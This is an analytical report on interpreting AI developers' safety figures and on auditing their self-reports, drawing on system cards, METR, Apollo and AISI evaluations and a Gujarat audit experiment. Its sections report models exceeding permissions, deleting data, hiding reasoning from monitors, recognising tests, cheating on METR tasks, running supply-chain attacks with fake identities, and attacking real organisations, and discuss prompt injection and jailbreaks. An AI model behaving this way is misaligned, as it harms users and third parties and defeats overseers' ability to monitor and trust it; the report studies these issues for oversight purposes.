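| Figure | What it measures | Who usually measures it | How it could improve without greater safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | How often a model handles harmful requests safely | The developer | The model has trained on similar requests, or refuses too much |
| Attack success rate | How often attacks get past the safeguards | The developer, hired testers or a government institute | The attackers use old methods or have little time |
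| Misbehaviour rate | How often a model deceives people or exceeds its permissions | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The model recognises the test, or the monitor misses more |
| Milestones completed | How much planned safety work is finished | The developer | The developer picks easy goals or changes hard ones |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has examples of the first three. OpenAI measures refusals by giving the model difficult requests based on real conversations and counting how often its responses stay within company policy. It turns off outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so that the score measures the model alone. OpenAI also counts refusals of harmless requests, as China's paired tests do, and reports that Astra improved on both measures.

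In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. On OpenAI's internal test, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. That makes successful attacks about 18 times rarer, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. On a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol.

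AISI has instead measured how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models, though the testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The time also depends on the testers' skill and tools, so it is comparable over time only if those stay similar.

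To estimate misbehaviour, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use and had Sol and Astra each produce the next step. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught only half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, almost all of the improvement would disappear. Some of the improvement is probably real, since OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can spot many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning.

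### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can rise just because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score and found that results on about half of the benchmarks closely followed capability. These included tests of truthfulness, presumably because a model that knows more makes fewer false statements, and tests with a fixed list of attacks. Results on tests in which attackers adapt to the model were much less closely related to capability. More capable models tended to score worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of the risk of helping with weapons.

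The 2024 correlations come from older models and may have changed, but the problem remains for any benchmark that mixes safety and skill. HealthBench, which OpenAI used to test Astra, measures both the quality and the safety of health advice, so a model could raise its score by learning more medicine. Patients would benefit, but the higher score would be poor evidence that the developer's safety work had succeeded, and the added capability could make the model more dangerous in other ways.

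### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of such recognition in 9.6 percent of Astra's attempts and 2.8 percent of Sol's, compared with a rate of 0.76 percent in the original conversations. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. So recognition that the models wrote down doesn't explain the improvement, though OpenAI couldn't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

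Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates of test recognition in its own scenarios. Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples, and in 50.6 percent when it used maximum reasoning. In one scenario Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that because Astra recognised tests so often, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

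METR (2026) described this problem in June, when it evaluated Sol. Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR added that it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra misbehaved less in OpenAI's tests and was harder to monitor. A lower rate of misbehaviour could mean that a model has become safer or that it has become better at hiding.

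Recognising a test can also skew a model's safety results in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separates a model's ability to detect a test from the effect of detection on its safety behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that the effect depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. Models that think a request is testing their abilities are more likely to comply with it, which could make them look less safe than they are.

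Developers could at least publish how easy their tests are to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures this for individual benchmarks, including some that developers use in system cards.

### Changing the scoring rule or the test

METR's evaluation of Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It bases the estimate on more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

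| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. They are also estimates of capability, so even a reliable rise from 11 to 71 hours would not mean the model had become safer.

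Scores that include safety depend on similar choices. On the hardest version of HealthBench, Astra beat the older GPT-5.5 by 0.4 points (34.2 to 33.8). After OpenAI adjusted for answer length, the gap was 5.1 points (36.6 to 31.5). The adjustment is reasonable because a longer answer has more chances to earn marks, but it means that most of the reported gain over GPT-5.5 comes from Astra's shorter answers.

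The tests also change between reports. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards directly. It introduced its current refusal tests because earlier ones had become too easy to show much progress, and it has retired two prompt-injection tests for the same reason. It also now tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour, up from six.

Developers often build new tests from cases that existing models handle badly, which gives the next model an advantage. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 100 of 1,000 prompts, but only ten prompts defeat both. If the developer builds a test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0 percent and the new one 90 percent, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expected older models to do worse because the attacks were designed to defeat those models.

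Keeping the same test for years doesn't work well either. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. This was another test of capability, but a safety test can become useless just as quickly once every new model gets full marks.

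The solution is for developers to run the old and new models on both the old and new tests, so that readers can separate a change in the models from a change in the questions. OpenAI does half of this when it runs Sol on the tests it built for Astra.

### Anthropic's grades for its own safety work

Anthropic grades its own progress on the safety roadmap that replaced its pledge to pause. Its public archive, *Previous goals*, lists the original wording and deadline of every goal it has completed or significantly changed, so outsiders can check its grades against what it first promised.

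Five goals had left the roadmap by 19 October 2026. Anthropic counts four as completed and one as retired, a completion rate of 80 percent, or 100 percent if the retired goal is excluded. One of the four met only a revised deadline, so the rate would be at most 60 percent if all five goals were held to their original dates.

The retired goal concerned Claude's Constitution, a document that describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic had planned, by 1 October, to test its models and training data systematically against the document and to have people search thoroughly for flaws in its arguments that the models were aligned. It reported the goal as retired, though in effect it had partly missed it. It did much of the planned work, but wrote that it had not tested the arguments "as extensively as we had intended". It had also stopped routine checks of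 the training data because they found nothing that its existing reviews had not already caught.

The goal whose deadline Anthropic revised was to explore how research would work under extreme security. Anthropic moved the deadline for one part, an inventory of what would be needed and a first cost estimate, from 15 May to 30 September because it had prioritized other security work. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the main parts, although it had not focused on physical security, which was in the original plan. Anthropic disclosed both the delay and the omission, so readers have the information to disagree with its assessment.

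Anthropic finished another goal almost three months early. It had set out to build an automated system that could find ways past its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the people in its bug bounty programme combined. It compared the system with the best human submission on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Matching the best submission on each question is slightly easier than matching everyone's combined findings, because hundreds of people may find a wider range of weaknesses. The result shows that Anthropic has become better at finding holes in its filters, but this makes users safer only if it then repairs them.

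Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the overall risk from its models and have had some outside review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February report's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It still found the report's support for the conclusion inadequate after Anthropic proposed changes.

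METR was more positive about a separate Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. METR saw the unredacted version, so it could check material that the public could not. These reviews test particular arguments and don't audit the grades on the roadmap. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request an outside review of a Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August edition.

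### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes publish results that reflect badly on them. OpenAI's card for Astra reports that the model had become harder to monitor, and that it searched for passwords and other credentials without permission more often than Sol. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from the US government's CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another technique, gave attackers about a 50 percent chance of taking over a user's session.

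The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the original news report did not name them.

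GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI had been trying to stop its models from giving up too early, and Jain said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles without it also exceeding its permissions. So the progress OpenAI had reported less than four weeks earlier did not carry over to the next version. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and continue training from the same base model (Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

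OpenAI's decision to give up a product launch is better evidence that it takes its internal tests seriously than a favourable score would be. But without the scores or the required standard, outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether a slightly better one would have gone on sale. If OpenAI publishes full results only for the models it releases, a chart of those results will also make its record look better, because it will leave out the models that did worst.

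### One model, two sets of results

OpenAI and AISI both turned off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and tested whether Astra would stay within its permissions during difficult cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI placed vulnerable systems near the assigned target to tempt the model to cheat. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked those systems in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none.

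AISI simulated tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed reachable by accident. It counted how often models completed a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2 percent for Astra, 6.3 percent for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive the software's developers. It was the more dangerous model in AISI's test, although OpenAI's test had found it safer.

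One possible explanation is that Astra learned to avoid certain kinds of cheating but did not apply the lesson to an attack that looked different. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and it cautions that its own test covers only two planted services. Another possible explanation is that completing a supply-chain attack takes skill, so a weaker model might try and fail. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often.

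Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it may have attacked because it thought nobody would get hurt. But in a separate AISI evaluation on the live internet, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in ten of 122 runs. AISI attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to Sol. Anthropic had already disclosed that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during its own tests, so in that case the company and the institute found the same kind of problem.

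The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, which includes early results from AISI, reports attacks in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The first rate, 12 percent, is well below the 29.2 percent that AISI later announced, perhaps because AISI had changed the test or what it counted as an attack. The card also reports that AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the unfavourable findings, but it left them out of the seven-point summary at the top of the card.

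### Features of an informative series

A developer's progress figures are much easier to interpret if it uses the same test, instructions, scoring rule and monitor for every model. When the test becomes too easy, the developer can add a harder one and run both for at least one generation of models. It should also check whether the monitor still works, for example by planting known misbehaviour.

Each rate needs a stated denominator, even when the count is zero, because no attacks in 30 runs is much weaker evidence than no attacks in 3,000. OpenAI's 34 serious flags are more informative because readers know they came from 54,218 tasks. But AISI's 122 runs covered several models, so the total alone doesn't give the rate for Mythos 5 or Sol.

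The series should include failures: models the developer held back, measures that got worse, and goals it missed or dropped. Anthropic's archive does this for its roadmap. OpenAI could do the same for its models by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the tests it reported for Astra and Sol.

Someone outside the company should also repeat the measurements. Rerunning the developer's own test can reveal scoring errors, while a different test of the same behaviour, like AISI's, can show whether an improvement holds in unfamiliar situations. METR has started comparing companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. If METR repeated the assessment with the same method and access, the results could show whether those risks were growing or shrinking, without relying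 on the companies' choice of tests.

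## Ways to make self-reports more reliable

A company that cares only about money will misreport its compliance whenever doing so pays. Suppose a false report gains the company G, for instance by letting it launch a product earlier. Let a be the chance that someone audits the report, d the chance that the audit detects the falsehood, and P the penalty. Misreporting pays when

G > a × d × P

If auditors examine half of all reports and catch 40 percent of the false ones they examine, a false report has a 20 percent chance of being caught. With a penalty of $1 million, a false report pays on average if it is worth more than $200,000. Doubling any one of the number of audits, the detection rate or the penalty would double that threshold.

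The formula leaves out conscience and reputation, which probably restrain most companies more than fines do. It also doesn't account for honest mistakes, since a company that believes its report is accurate has no reason to fear an audit.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in less than a day. If an honest report would delay a launch and cost such a company $5 million, a single fine would not deter it from lying even if detection were certain. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the state would have to prove 25 violations and impose the maximum fine for each to cancel out the gain. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, but at the same chance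 of detection, one such fine would offset a gain of only $600,000.

SB 53 also excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it gives the state more to prove.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can also sue under other laws, and on 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI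 lab has identified.

Taking back profits deters misreporting less when detection is unlikely. If a company has a 20 percent chance of being caught, and would then lose its gain and pay the $1 million, misreporting is still profitable on average when the gain is above $250,000. With an 80 percent chance of being caught, the gain would have to be above $4 million.

The False Claims Act, under which MORSECORP paid to settle over its false score, ties the penalty to the harm. A company that obtains federal money by a false claim can owe three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim. If the government's loss equals the company's gain, cheating is profitable only when the chance of having to pay is below one in three, however large the contract. Settlements are usually smaller than the maximum, so the chance of having to pay must be higher than that to deter cheating.

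The Act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. The MORSECORP case began with such a suit. An employee often knows about a false report that an auditor would take months to find, so this reward can raise the chance of detection without extra audits. But the Act applies to AI developers only where a false statement affects what the government pays. It could cover a false safety claim in a sale to a federal agency, but probably not one in a framework that a company publishes for California.

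SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation when they disclose information to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, but it offers them no reward. It doesn't mention disclosures to outside evaluators. That omission became important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals made detection less likely, whatever the reason for them.

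### Correcting a figure by sampling

An audit can also correct a self-reported percentage without examining every requirement. Suppose a developer faces 1,000 requirements and claims to meet 900. An auditor checks 60 of the 900 claims at random and can confirm 42, or 70 percent. If the 100 requirements reported as unmet are in fact unmet, the best estimate is that the developer meets 0.70 × 900 = 630 requirements, or 63 percent of the total.

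The estimate is rough because the sample is small. The standard error of the 70 percent is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60), or about 5.9 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 58 to 82 percent of the claims, which gives a corrected compliance figure of roughly 53 to 73 percent. The auditor can still reject the developer's 90 percent, but would need about four times as many items to halve the width of the interval.

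The method fails if the developer chooses the sample. The developer could easily pick 60 of the 630 true claims, the auditor would confirm them all, and the false 90 percent figure would appear correct.

Advance notice causes a subtler error. Suppose the auditor names the 60 items a week ahead, and the developer fixes nine of the 18 that would have failed. The auditor then confirms 51 and estimates compliance at 76.5 percent, although the nine repairs raised the true figure only from 63 to 63.9 percent. To prevent this, the developer should hand over the evidence for all 900 claims before the auditor draws the sample. If the auditor has to see a control working, they should visit without warning.

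The correction should also account for false claims that the auditor passes. If the auditor confirms 20 percent of false claims, a confirmation rate of 70 percent means that only 62.5 percent of the claims are true, and the corrected figure falls to about 56 percent. Planted faults would show the auditor how large this correction should be.

A random sample is good at revealing widespread misreporting but is likely to miss a single important lie. If four of the 900 claims concern critical safeguards, a sample of 60 has about a 76 percent chance of missing all four. An auditor should therefore examine every critical claim and sample only the rest.

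### The experiment in Gujarat

Auditors may have their own reasons to overlook false claims. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the companies they examined no longer chose and paid them. They ran the two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

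Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured the pollution in their air and water. The written rules were sensible. Audit teams needed new certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report.

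Despite these rules, plants could shop for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

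- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not where it would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

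Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they looked plausible. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

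About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. This is rare evidence that better reporting can reduce harm as well as make figures more accurate.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and keep filing inaccurate reports, and even with back-checks, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency unless they were randomly assigned.

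### What this means for AI developers that choose their auditors

AI developers mostly choose their own outside assessors, and some pay them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unfavourable finding than an auditor with no such ties.

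Common proposals for AI auditors include certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence. Gujarat already had all three while its auditors were misreporting. These measures may help, but the client still controls the auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues recommend that no audit firm depend too heavily on one client. They note that other professions have capped one client's share of a firm's fees at 10 or 15 percent, which may be hard to copy in an industry with so few clients. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies being audited.

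To copy the Gujarat system directly, a regulator would collect a fee from every frontier developer, assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat part of each audit. Random assignment would vary the pairings less with about five developers and a handful of qualified teams than it did with hundreds of factories, but developers still could not dismiss a critical auditor or reward a friendly one. These back-checks would work best for tests that a second team can rerun, such as a count of refusals. Two teams might honestly disagree about whether a safety case is adequate, so it would be a mistake to pay auditors for agreeing with the back-check on that question.

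### Four levels of assurance

Even an independent auditor can conclude only as much as their time and access allow. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a little non-public information | Standard tests revealed no glaring dangers | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
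| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, safety cases and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its rules in the areas examined | Problems outside those areas, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or several parties colluding |
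| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's tests, and they check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 aim to catch a company that sets out to deceive. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began quickly.

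Under the proposal, someone other than the audited company must pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. The Gujarat results are a reason to make that change sooner, because auditors there who depended on their clients misreported even simple measurements.

### Where current arrangements fall

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but a yearly audit could provide either of the first two levels of assurance. If the auditors spend three weeks on the company's documents and one model, they will provide AAL-1. If they also interview staff and rerun tests over several months, they could reach AAL-2. The developer hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

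Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies voluntarily pledged in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord has no clear place on the scale because, as CNBC points out, nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, what they could see or who they would report to. A company could meet the pledge by hiring an auditor for two weeks.

On 12 September Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see by testing the model.

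Anthropic moved first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. If METR can follow evidence across the company for months, the arrangement would meet most of the conditions for AAL-2. It would fall short of AAL-3, which requires several years of oversight and the authority to examine anything.

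OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will investigate whether models try to undermine the measures meant to align or control them.
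- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a score, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, though it will also publish findings.

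Like parts of AAL-2, the first three give deep access to a limited area. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but the agreement fixes which run it examines. The largest run is a sensible choice because it may carry the most risk. But a clean result there would reveal little about smaller runs, for the same reason that a developer shouldn't pick an auditor's sample.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than auditing, a criticism Mowshowitz (2026) also makes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme and thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge.

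The main dispute is over access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

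These restrictions matter most when a company is deliberately concealing something. An employee who knows that a report is false is unlikely to tell an assessor so if the company will know about the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, so some of the audit's findings would depend on another self-report.

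Apollo did secure some useful terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publicly describe the limits on its work and say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Brundage and colleagues go further and suggest that auditors should count it against a company when it withholds access without good reason, which would leave companies with less to gain from refusing.

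By late November neither company's programme had run long enough to show whether embedded evaluators change what a developer does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that this may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. A public report that disproves a claim before the next launch would be a good early sign, particularly if the developer then delays the launch.

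### Cost, leaks and the supply of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, an AAL-2 audit would cost at least 0.2 percent of that revenue. Even if staff time doubles the bill, cost isn't a strong objection to the audit. Smaller developers would have a stronger objection if a law imposed the same audit on them, which is an argument for matching the audit level to the danger of the models.

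Outside access creates a security risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026. It reports that attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and that attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems, but it believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator that held several developers' secrets would be a much more attractive target, and could also carry ideas from one competitor to another.

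Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by reading sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and by dividing it so that no one person sees everything. More advanced methods let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, while hiding the test from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have helped try one such system, but only on small models that the public doesn't use. None of this removes the risk, so auditors should have access to the weights only when a claim can't be tested in another way. Few claims about policy, incidents or release decisions require access to the weights.

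The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and argues that its work would give false assurance about the areas it never reaches. Large banks, he notes, have whole teams of resident examiners.

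If a small team draws claims at random from a full list, instead of checking whatever it reaches first, it can calculate how uncertain its result is. Even 60 checks chosen this way can expose a badly inflated figure. But six people can't rule out a single hidden failure in a company that produces far more records than they can read.

Funding has begun to arrive. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Finding experts will take longer, partly because many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let others with such ties assist if they disclose those ties. That seems a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, although it lets people with a financial interest do some of the technical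 work.

The last objection is that audits turn into checks of paperwork. This happened in Gujarat, where auditors filed complete, correctly formatted reports in which many of the numbers were false. The colleges checked those reports by measuring the pollution again at the same outlets, rather than by reviewing the paperwork more carefully. AI auditors can similarly rerun safety tests, try to steal a decoy file from the weight store, or plant a forbidden action to see whether the monitor raises an alarm. Audit conclusions should also lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, so that a company can't rely on an old certificate.

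### Matching the remedy to the error

Each remedy works on some kinds of misreporting and does little about others.

| What goes wrong | Remedy most likely to catch it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording lets the company choose a flattering interpretation | The auditor sets the criteria before seeing the results | Two auditors may still disagree |
| Staff honestly believe that a control works | Tests of a random sample, with planted faults | A sample can miss a rare but serious failure |
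| The company leaves out bad results | Access to complete logs, and records that someone else holds | Nobody can find a result that the company never recorded |
| Someone knowingly makes a false statement | Whistleblowers, continuous monitoring and large penalties | Insiders may be too afraid to speak |
| The auditor is lenient | Assignment and payment by a third party, with back-checks | Some judgements are hard to repeat |
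| Nobody has noticed an incident | Better monitoring, tested from outside | Monitors also miss things |

Penalties can make some of these errors worse by discouraging companies from correcting them. Suppose a company discovers that a statement it made in good faith is wrong. If it stays silent, the statement becomes a knowing falsehood. But with a 20 percent chance of detection and a $1 million fine, silence has an expected cost of $200,000, which is cheaper than a correction that brings the full fine. A regulator should therefore reduce or waive the fine for companies that correct a report promptly and before an auditor selects it, as the EPA does for companies that disclose their own violations. If the discount were still available once the audit began, companies would have no reason to look for their own mistakes until then.
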